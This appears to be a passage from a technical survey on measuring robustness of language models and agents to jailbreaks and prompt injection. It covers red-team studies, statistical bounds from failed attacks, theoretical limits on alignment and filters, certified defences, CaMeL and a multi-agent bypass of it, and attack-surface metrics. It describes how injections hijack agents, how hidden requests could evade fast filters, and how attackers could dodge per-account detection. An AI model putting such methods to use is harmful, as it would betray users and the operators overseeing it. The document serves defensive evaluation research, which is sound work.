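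Two other papers try to make the comparison fairer. *MultiBreak* (2026) uses the same harmful goals for single messages and for conversations, allows one attempt at each, and finds that the conversations expose more weaknesses. But one attempt at a six-turn conversation sends six messages, so the conversations get more queries. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) roughly equalises the queries by limiting conversations to five turns and letting PAIR, the attack that rewrites a refused request, query the target up to five times. PAIR remembers its earlier tries, but the target sees each new message without any history. A difference in results between PAIR and the conversational attack would therefore be some evidence of how much a shared conversation helps, though the two attacks also write their messages differently.

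A cleaner experiment would give four attackers the same goals, judge and number of queries. The first would send varied messages without reading the replies. The second would read each reply and then start a new conversation with a better message. The third would read the replies and stay in the same conversation. The fourth would send the third's messages, in order, to a new copy of the model. The third and fourth would send identical messages, so any advantage of the third would have to come from fitting each message to the reply before it. None of the experiments above includes all four attackers.

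### An early test on agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured repetition and search separately on the same model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes attacks on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo and added some tasks of its own.

The first of these experiments only repeated the attacks. CAISI tested five tasks an attacker might want the agent to do, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

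With a 57% chance of success on each independent try, practically every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries. About a fifth still failed, so some must have had a chance far below 57%, which is the same pattern as in the Beta model. This variation also makes the average a poor summary of the danger, because CAISI found a low success rate for stealing large amounts of data and a high one for running a malicious program, which can enable further attacks.

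In the other experiment, red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute looked for better attacks. They developed new injections on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and chat service, although the red-teamers had not designed them for those environments.

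The increase from 11% to 81% is much larger than the one from repetition, but the two experiments used different sets of tasks, so the difference between the increases isn't meaningful. Repetition also requires up to 25 attempts on every victim, whereas the red-teamers did their search beforehand and then needed only one attempt per victim. CAISI's post doesn't report the hours or number of queries spent on red-teaming, so a defender can't tell from it how much effort it took to reach 81%.

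Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. In a follow-up a year later, CAISI mentioned an evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable than leading US models. NIST cited CAISI's work on hijacking in 2026, when it asked the public for information about the security of agents in a Federal Register notice.

### Thousands of successes from a few tricks

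Developers also run automated attackers against a model, collect all the injections that work and train the model to resist them. He et al. tested the assumption that a better attacker produces a better defence. They used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections.

PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks for 250 training steps. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B, the injection counts were nearly equal, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

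The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour. They then tested the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One attack was fixed, and the other two were searches with about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

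| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four cases, the tool with more successes led to the weaker defence, but three of the four differences come to only one or two tasks, and on Llama the two collections were almost the same size. The claim that more successes made the defence worse depends mainly on the first row, and the second row, for the same model, shows a slight difference in the opposite direction. Even for the largest difference, 19 against 11, a statistical test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.06. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of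 times*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots and not typical use.

PISmith supplied 2,850 more working attacks on Qwen3-4B, but they did not consistently help the defender. He and colleagues think this is because many of the attacks were the same trick in different words. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by reusing it on the next task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

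To check their explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked. They used these descriptions to build a dictionary of basic strategies, then scored how well it explained attacks from a separate collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a tool keeps discovering new strategies, its score should keep rising as it collects more attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 training steps.

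The fall is odd, because collecting more attacks can't remove strategies that a tool has already found. He and colleagues suggest that the repeated attacks came to dominate the calculation that builds the dictionary, a plausible explanation that they call only likely. If so, the score depends on how prominent a strategy is in the collection as well as whether it is there. The score also depends on a language model's judgement and on one separate collection of attacks.

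The PIPETTE system gives the attacking model an extra reward for a successful injection that the existing dictionary can't explain. Its scores reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Against agents trained with PIPETTE, the two searching attacks succeeded on 0 to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to variety. The search programs used a small 4-billion-parameter model to write their injections, and a more capable attacker might do better within the same 250 attempts.

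The same experiments show that a defence can look robust because the agent completes fewer tasks of any kind. Before fine-tuning on the tools' attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. Afterwards, it completed only 15 to 16%. An agent that gives up whenever it sees something suspicious will rarely follow an attacker's instructions, but it will also fail to do what the user asked. A low attack success rate should therefore be reported with the share of attack-free tasks that the system still completes.

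### What a success rate has to state

Two valid tests of the same model can produce attack success rates of 1% and 95%, so a rate is only meaningful alongside the test conditions. Five of these conditions matter most.

First, a report should describe the attacker. "Human red-teaming" could mean one employee working for an afternoon or 500 people competing for prizes, and an automated attack depends heavily on the model that writes the messages. The report should also say whether the attacker knew how the defence worked, which made a difference of 19 percentage points for MELON.

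Access covers what the attacker could reach, from the bare model to the finished product. The Grok result shows that even a single setting should be recorded. Feedback should be recorded separately, because some attackers in these tests saw a filter's confidence score after each try, while others saw only the text of the reply.

Testers should report the budget in queries as well as attempts, and include the work done before the test. CAISI's 81% success rate came from one attempt per task, but specialists had developed the attack beforehand. Where possible, testers should report the success rate at several budgets, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues did with 10 and 50 interactions, because a single figure can't show whether the rate was still rising when the test ended.

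A search that ends at the first apparent success may have ended at a judge's mistake. This may partly explain why Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 20.8% when three judges had to agree. One success is enough to show that a goal is reachable, but a developer who wants to repair the system needs the search to continue until it stops finding new kinds of attack.

A usable statement of robustness might include the attack's limits and the rule for counting successes. For example, XTeaming got GPT-5 to comply with 25.2% of 159 HarmBench requests. The attack had access only to the text of GPT-5's replies and was limited to ten interactions per request, with three retries per turn and no restarts. A success counted only if three judges agreed on it. With up to 50 interactions and its own judge, the same attack had a success rate of 56.6% against GPT-5.

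## What can and cannot be bounded

Even a carefully stated success rate describes a search that is already over. A company whose system came through the test wants to know how likely a later attacker is to succeed. One working attack is enough to prove that a system can fail, but no number of failed attacks proves that it can't. The argument that a failed search sets no general upper limit on the risk rests on five premises:

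- Nobody can try every input.
- Nobody has shown that the probability of failure on the untried inputs is zero.
- Attackers choose inputs after seeing replies, so the attempts in a test do not represent later ones.
- Attack methods improve after the test.
- No proof makes a working input computationally hard to find.

The conclusion is only that testing alone cannot give a limit that holds for every attacker. Limits that hold under stated conditions may still be possible.

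### How well the premises hold up

There are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, which is too many to try. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, contrast this with older research on image classifiers, where the attacker could change each pixel only slightly and the defender knew which images to worry about. Researchers who study language models almost always let the attacker send anything.

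A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, parameterised queries protect a database against every text a visitor could type. But a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people struggle to judge whether a model's instructions for a bomb would work. A rule such as "the assistant never sends this file to an outside address" is exact enough, so proofs are more realistic for an agent's actions than for the content of a chat.

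The probability that an attack succeeds is rarely known to be zero, because a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. That would be acceptable if the probability were small enough. If no input had more than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working, an attacker who made a billion attempts a second for a century would almost certainly fail. But a test measures the average probability over the inputs the tester tried, while an attacker looks for the input with the highest probability. The highest can be far above the average, as CAISI's red-teamers showed when they wrote more effective injections for the same model.

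Testers could address the problem of unrepresentative attempts by sampling attackers instead. A random sample of attackers, each free to learn from the model's replies, could be used to estimate how the whole population would fare. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) does this with an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. It treats everything one player sends at one level as a single draw from a population of attackers, and measures the share of draws that fail. This accounts for learning within a session, but the players may not resemble the attackers the company fears, since someone playing for fun may give up long before a criminal would. The population also changes when the defence does, because people attack different defences differently.

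Both defenders and attackers improve after a test. A company can patch its service and test it again every month, so it might accept a limit that soon expires. Annual car inspections work this way because cars wear out at a fairly predictable rate, but someone may publish a new jailbreak the day after a test, so the company can't tell from the result how long it will last.

The premise about computation comes from a comparison with encryption. Guessing a 128-bit key is also a search, but at a billion billion guesses a second, trying half of the keys would take about five trillion years. No similar calculation exists for jailbreaks. Cryptographers have no absolute proof either. They assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, largely because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed, so a failed search can sometimes justify a great deal of confidence. But those decades went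 into a few exactly stated problems, while each new language model is a new problem that testers may have only weeks to study, and searches against earlier models and defences have often succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that automated programs still find it hard to search for attacks on language models and that people do better. This difficulty affects testers too, and a tester who struggles to find an attack has not shown that the next attacker will also struggle.

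### Six thousand failed emails

A public experiment from 2026 shows how much a failed search for an attack can establish. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an email assistant called Fiu that was given a file of secrets, which anyone was invited to try to extract by email. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions never to reveal the file or carry out commands because of something in an email. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, some posing as administrators or inventing emergencies and others writing in French, Spanish or Italian, but the secrets never leaked.

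Statisticians have a simple rule for such results. If n independent attempts have all failed, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 6,000 emails the limit is 3/6,000, or 0.05% per attempt. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts at that rate would succeed with probability

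1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 = 99.3%.

After 6,000 failed attempts, a tester still cannot rule out a success rate at which a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in N later attempts is at most 1%, a tester needs about 300 × N failures, which is three million for 10,000 later attempts.

Even the limit of 0.05% holds only if the attempts were independent, and many were not. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each person's emails either all succeeded or all failed, the experiment had about 2,000 independent attempts, and the limit rises to 0.15% per person. At that rate, a thousand new people would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

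Fiu also handled emails in batches at first, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later changed the set-up so that Fiu read each email afresh. But after about 500 emails, Fiu had written in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant that expects attacks may resist them better than one whose inbox is full of ordinary messages, so the failed attacks may overstate how safe Fiu would be in normal use.

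Later attempts must also resemble the ones in the test, and this is the condition an iterative attacker is most likely to break. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply, because answering every email would have cost too much. Fiu was still able to reply, and part of the challenge was to persuade it to, but the senders got almost no feedback and could hardly learn from the emails that had failed. Irarrázaval thinks an attack with 20 emails back and forth is more dangerous than 20 separate emails.

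He came away less worried about prompt injection, which seems fair for emails sent blind to a strong model. A few lines of instructions were enough to hold off two thousand people. He expects weaker models would have done worse.

### A prompt for every unwanted behaviour

Wolf and co-authors approached the problem from the other side, by asking whether a low failure rate on ordinary inputs can protect a model against chosen ones. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

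P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊.

P₋ behaves badly in some respect, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α very small. But a language model adapts to the text in front of it, and in this framework it does so as a detective weighs evidence. After a text s, the odds of the bad part against the good part become

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

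An attacker who writes sentences typical of P₋ makes the second factor grow with each one. Wolf and colleagues assume that every such sentence adds, on average, at least β to the logarithm of that factor. They can then prove that some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4),

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of P₋, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

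Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.01. The formula gives 2.7, so three sentences are enough. If training makes the bad part another billion times rarer, the formula gives 4.7, or five sentences. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so after this improvement in ordinary use, the attacker needs only about two more sentences.

Other safeguards on the model have a similarly limited effect in this theory. If the service generates n replies and shows the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln(n)/β more sentences, which is less than one extra sentence when n is a thousand. A standing instruction to behave well helps in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's early refusals strengthen the good part, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single message.

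The result, often summed up as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be triggered", depends on strong assumptions. The bad part must remain bad whatever text comes before it, and its sentences must keep differing from those of the good part however long the prompt gets. Nobody can separate a real model into these parts to check this, so Wolf and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 chat model and a copy they had trained to behave badly as stand-ins. Prompts generated by the bad copy made the original behave badly after about three sentences, as their estimates predicted. They tested attitudes, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration, and the results may not carry over to knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

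The theorem also applies only to the model, so it doesn't prove that every chat service can be broken. A separate filter might easily notice several sentences typical of a badly behaved model. But the theorem does explain how a model could fail once in a billion ordinary conversations and still fail reliably on a short prompt chosen to make it fail.

### What filters cannot detect

Filters also have theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument for such limits on time-lock puzzles, which use cryptography to hide a message until a later time. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a long calculation whose steps must be done one after another. In the best-known version, the solver has to square a number repeatedly.

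An attacker could lock a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle and hide the puzzle in a harmless-looking prompt, since an innocent message can be written in many ways and the choice of wording can carry a code. A model that can decode the wording recovers the puzzle, spends the time to open it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't run long enough to open the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, such a filter can't even tell these prompts from innocent ones.

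The proof shows that there is a model for which no fast filter works. Ball and colleagues construct this model themselves and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that contrived weaknesses have turned up in practice before, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that once seemed theoretical and in 2016 cost its victims over $60 million. Their broader claim, that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle, is true of filters meant to work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that a filter must fail on any particular commercial model.

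The assumption that the filter is much faster than the model is more realistic, because companies want filters to be cheap. If a company paid for a filter as powerful as the model, this proof would no longer apply, but Ball and colleagues ask who would then make sure that the filter was safe. Their other proofs apply even when the filter uses much more computation, but only if the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a built-in key that attackers can use.

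The result for filters that check the finished answer holds even if the filter is stronger than the model, but only for harm that is hard to recognise. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. A known recipe for a weapon is easier to recognise, and the theorem has little bearing on filters that look for one.

### Certificates for a defined set of changes

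The reliable limits cover only some inputs. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents *erase-and-check*, a defence only against attacks that add up to d tokens to a harmful request. GCG attacks have this form, with about 20 tokens added at the end. The defence runs a filter on the prompt with its last token removed, then with its last two removed, and so on up to d. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

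If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the added tokens are and however long the attacker ran GCG to find them. No test result could guarantee this. To find the certified detection rate, Kumar and colleagues only had to run their filter on unaltered harmful requests. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test requests with a small classifier trained for the task.

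The drawback of this defence is the computation it requires. It needs only d + 1 checks if the attacker adds tokens at the end of the prompt, but if the attacker can scatter them throughout, it has to try removing every possible combination. The table shows how quickly the number of checks grows. The numbers in the second column are calculated, and the others were measured with the small classifier on harmless prompts.

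| Scattered tokens covered | Versions of a 20-token prompt to check | Average time per prompt | Harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 100% |
| 2 | 211 | 0.32 seconds | 100% |
| 4 | 6,196 | 4.59 seconds | 100% |
| 6 | 60,460 | 28.11 seconds | 99.2% |

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught over 90% of GCG attacks of up to 20 tokens in less than 0.03 seconds, but it carries no guarantee. These attacks were designed to fool the filter without accounting for the random checks, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

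Randomised smoothing was developed for image classifiers. In a simple version for text, the defence makes many copies of the prompt, keeping each token with a probability of 10%, then runs a filter on each copy and takes the majority result. If the attacker has added five tokens, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies contain none of them and look just like copies of the original request. So if the filter would flag more than 85% of the original's copies, it will still flag a majority (0.59 × 0.85 = 50%). With seven added tokens, only 48% of the copies contain none of them, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. Keeping fewer tokens would cover longer additions, but it is hard to judge a request from a twentieth of its words. Kumar and colleagues report that erase-and-check gives significantly better guarantees than smoothing.

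Neither method covers a request that the attacker has reworded, translated or spread over a conversation, and most of the successful attacks in earlier sections did one of these. A certificate also doesn't cover a request that the filter fails to recognise in its plain form. If the filter is random, as Llama 2 was, the certificate covers one attempt at a time. With a 92% chance of detection on each of ten independent attempts, the guarantee would still allow a 57% chance that at least one gets through.

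### Limits on attempts, and detection across them

A company that can't reduce an attempt's chance of success to zero can try to limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has at most a probability p of success, the chance that any of N attempts succeeds is at most N × p, whether or not the attempts are independent. With the email experiment's limit of 0.05% for p, a cap of 20 attempts would keep the total risk at or below 1%.

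However, the cap applies to each account, and an attacker may have many. With 500 accounts, the same attacker again has 10,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once at that rate. If each account cost $2 to open, the attacker's costs would rise by $1,000. A cap therefore limits the total risk only to the extent that the company can tell when accounts belong to the same person. It also doesn't reduce p, which an attacker may raise by using what the first 20 replies reveal.

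A fixed cap is unpopular with heavy users, so companies may prefer to close an account only when its messages look suspicious. Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera and studied by Pfister and colleagues, gives some idea of how well this works. In the autumn of 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts to three OpenAI models, with different defences assigned at random. Successful players had usually failed many times first, which gives a defender failed attempts to detect. When GPT-4 was acting as a general chatbot with only a short instruction to protect the password, players who succeeded needed 4.7 prompts on average. With all the defences combined, they needed 86.6.

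Pfister and colleagues compared three defences that judge one message at a time: a search for telltale words, a second call to the model to check the exchange, and a longer instruction. Blocking a message when any of the three flagged it stopped 87% of attacks, but also blocked 38% of harmless messages that they wrote to look suspicious. Blocking a message only when all three flagged it reduced that 38% to 1%, but stopped only 15% of attacks.

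They then took successful attacks that had got past all three and checked the players' earlier messages in the same session. If the combined defence had ended each session after three flagged messages, it would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because it had flagged the players' earlier attempts even though it missed the final message.

The 75% figure comes from replaying recorded sessions. The players didn't know about the three-message rule, so they had no reason to word their attempts more carefully or start again under another name. A real attacker who knew the rule might do both, or practise on a different system first. The figure reflects the evidence careless attackers leave, and is probably too high for careful ones.

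Honest users are more likely to be wrongly flagged when their questions resemble attacks. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary messages but 26.3% of harmless messages that looked suspicious, such as a request to spell a phrase backwards for a treasure hunt. If these errors are independent, a rule that ends a session after three flags would end fewer than one in a thousand ordinary ten-message sessions, but about half of those made up of suspicious-looking messages. The rate for a company's own users might fall anywhere between these two, and a help desk that answers questions about passwords would be near the higher rate.

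Detection helps most against the longest searches. One attack by Davies and colleagues needed at least 660,000 queries and used accounts exempt from bans. If half of those queries had been flagged, and every account closed at its third flag, the attacker would have lost at least 110,000 accounts.

None of these measures work once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can query it as often as their computer allows, and the developer can't monitor the queries or close an account to stop them. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers can also retrain the model or remove parts of it until it stops refusing, so they don't need to search for a jailbreak. A company that runs such a model for its customers can still limit their accounts, but it can't limit what attackers do with their own copies.

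### Restricting what a deceived agent can do

A developer can assume that an agent's model will sometimes be deceived, and can limit the consequences. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this using the programmer Simon Willison's idea of splitting the agent between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A privileged model reads this request and writes a short program that fetches the applicants' details, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie. The privileged model never sees the details. A second, quarantined model reads them and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action. One rule might forbid sending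 private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

If an applicant has hidden an instruction to email everything to an outside address, the quarantined model may well be misled by it, but the model can't send email and the program contains no step that does. Outside text can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This limit doesn't depend on the wording of the injection, so trying more versions doesn't help the attacker get past it. A hidden instruction could still corrupt the summary, and the defence against that depends on the rules about data and on the model's judgement.

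The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also call the loss of usefulness comparatively modest.

They also found a way around the guarantee when several agents work together. In their demonstration, one agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three ran on GPT-5.2 and were protected by CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which treated the whole text, including the hidden instruction, as a request from its user. It then wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Each agent kept to its own plan, but text that was untrusted in one agent became trusted in the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions,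 any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest of the five they tested.

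Zero successes in such a test is much stronger evidence when the system's design explains the result. In another experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in five attacks on agents protected by CaMeL. Five failures alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. But the result is credible because the attack needed the database agent to add a step to its plan, which CaMeL doesn't allow.

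The guarantee also depends on the rules being right and the software enforcing them correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the rules off in their experiments, so their results concern only the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL's rules apply to one moment at a time and can't easily express requirements on a whole run, such as "if the agent cancels a booking, it must eventually make another". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that information can leak through timing, for example if a task takes longer when a secret has a certain value. It also calls for a machine-checkable proof of the security claims.

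The biggest drawback is that such an agent can't do some tasks. CaMeL's privileged model must write its plan before the data is read, which is a problem when a user says "do whatever Anna asks for in her email". A 2025 paper on similar designs, which Willison quotes on his weblog, says they deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks and describes this as a good trade-off for security. This limit is easier to accept for an agent that files invoices than for a general assistant. CaMeL also offers no protection against jailbreaks, because it trusts whatever the user asks for.

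## Attack surface in software security and what carries over

Limiting what a deceived agent can do follows an older practice in software security. Developers expect their programs to contain flaws that nobody has found yet, so they give attackers fewer ways in and less to gain from getting in. They call this reducing the attack surface, the set of ways an attacker can enter a system and cause damage. Researchers have been trying to measure the attack surface since 2003. Measuring it requires no test attacks, so the result doesn't depend on how hard a tester tried.

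### Counting the ways into Windows

Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, listed 17 features that attackers of Windows were likely to use and called them attack vectors. They included open sockets (connection points where a program accepts data from a network), services running with full control of the machine, and guest accounts. Howard counted how many of each a running copy of Windows had, gave each one a weight, and called the weighted total the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

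*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) generalised this. It describes an attack surface by the programs and data an attacker can target or use along the way, the channels that lead to them and the access rights that protect them. It also adds three vectors for scripting features in the browser and email program. In the resulting calculation, an open socket adds 1.0 to the total. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator, so a service that does both adds 2.1.

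Windows NT 4.0 with its web server, IIS, scored 598.3. After the researchers followed a security checklist by turning off services, removing accounts and tightening permissions, it scored 395.4. On Windows 2000, a similar checklist lowered the score from 342.2 to 305.1. Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another), infected many Windows machines but not those set up this way.

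However, the total is a poor guide to which machines were at risk. Windows NT 4.0 with the checklist scored higher than Windows 2000 without it, yet Code Red infected Windows 2000 machines in their default state and did not infect those configured according to the checklists. Howard and colleagues warn against reading too much into the total because it adds up different kinds of features. They recommend comparing one kind of feature at a time, and only between versions of the same system. They write that comparing Windows with Linux would be a big mistake.

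### Methods, channels and data

Howard had chosen his vectors and weights from his knowledge of Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried his approach on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose weights and had to count every vector equally. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, therefore start from something an analyst can look for in any program. Many attacks require the attacker to send data into the program or get data out of it, which involves three kinds of resource:

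- Methods are the functions in the program's code. A method that receives data from outside is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. Both can be indirect. For example, if one method receives a visitor's password and passes it to another for checking, the other is an indirect entry point.
- Channels, such as sockets, are the means by which an attacker connects to the program.
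- Untrusted data items are files, cookies, database records and similar items that remain after the program stops and that an attacker can also reach. An attacker might write to a file that the program reads the next day.

Each resource r contributes its damage potential-effort ratio:

der(r) = damage potential of r / effort needed to use r.

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type, since a file can contain a program but a Windows registry entry can't. For all three, the attacker's effort depends on the access rights they must first acquire. The analyst ranks the possible privileges, protocols, types and access rights and gives each a number.

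The measurement consists of three sums, one for each kind of resource:

( Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ),

where m runs over the entry and exit points, c over the channels and d over the untrusted data items.

Manadhata and Wing derive this from a standard estimate of risk, in which each event counts in proportion to its probability. For methods, that would be

Σ p(m) × der(m),

where p(m) is the probability that method m has a flaw an attacker can exploit. They set every p to 1, because such probabilities are hard to estimate and a method that looks sound today may turn out to have a flaw.

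They also prove, without using numbers, that if system A has every resource of system B and at least one more, and the two are otherwise alike, then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has others. A "potential attack" here is any sequence of steps in which data enters or leaves the system, including ordinary use.

### Two FTP servers compared

Manadhata, Wing and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, applied the metric to two file-transfer server programs, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2. They found the entry and exit points by searching the code for calls to standard functions that read or write data. They scored damage potential by the account a method runs under, giving 5 for root (which has full control of the machine), 4 for ProFTPD's own special account and 3 for an ordinary logged-in user. They scored effort by the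 access an attacker needs to use the method, giving 5 for root, 3 for a login and 1 for guest, anonymous or unauthenticated access.

| Program | Method runs as | Attacker needs access as | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | Root | Root | 16 | 5/5 | 16.0 |
| ProFTPD | Root | Logged-in user | 25 | 5/3 | 41.7 |
| ProFTPD | Root | Not logged in | 27 | 5/1 | 135.0 |
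| ProFTPD | Special account | Logged-in user | 10 | 4/3 | 13.3 |
| ProFTPD | Special account | Not logged in | 19 | 4/1 | 76.0 |
| ProFTPD | Special account | Anonymous visitor | 10 | 4/1 | 40.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | Root | Logged-in user | 11 | 5/3 | 18.3 |
| Wu-FTPD | Root | Not logged in | 39 | 5/1 | 195.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | Logged-in user | Logged-in user | 14 | 3/3 | 14.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | Logged-in user | Anonymous visitor | 14 | 3/1 | 42.0 |
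| Wu-FTPD | Logged-in user | Guest | 41 | 3/1 | 123.0 |

The contributions add up to 322.0 for ProFTPD and 392.3 for Wu-FTPD. (The published summary gives 312.99 for ProFTPD, apparently a misprint.) Half of Wu-FTPD's total comes from 39 entry and exit points that run as root and are open to people who haven't logged in.

Each program opened one channel, which scored 1. For data items, ProFTPD scored 18.9 and Wu-FTPD 17.6. Wu-FTPD scored lower despite having more items, 44 against 42, because 23 of them required root access and so counted for little. ProFTPD therefore had the smaller attack surface for methods and the larger one for data. Manadhata and colleagues suggest that an administrator who fears an intruder taking over the machine should choose ProFTPD, and one who cares most about the stored files should choose Wu-FTPD.

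The numbers assigned to privileges and access rights are a matter of judgement. To see how much they mattered, Manadhata and colleagues doubled all of them, then doubled only the largest, then halved only the smallest. The ranking stayed the same each time, but doubling all of them could not have changed it, because doubling both the numerator and denominator of a ratio leaves the ratio the same.

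A more thorough check did reverse the ranking. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) varied the gap between adjacent levels from 1 to 20. With a gap of 2 for privileges and 17 for access rights, ProFTPD scored 349.7 on methods and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD had the larger attack surface, at 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. Root counted as about 12 times as dangerous as an ordinary account in this second case, up from 1.7 times in the original comparison. The researchers recommend a medium gap for privileges so that both sets of numbers influence the result. This sensibly balances the calculation, but it isn't evidence about how much damage attackers do with each privilege.

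### How well the metric predicts attacks

Wu-FTPD had more reported vulnerabilities than ProFTPD in all three public databases that the 2006 comparison checked (1 to 0, 4 to 2, and 7 to 3). This fits the scores for methods, but with only one pair of programs, a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the right one.

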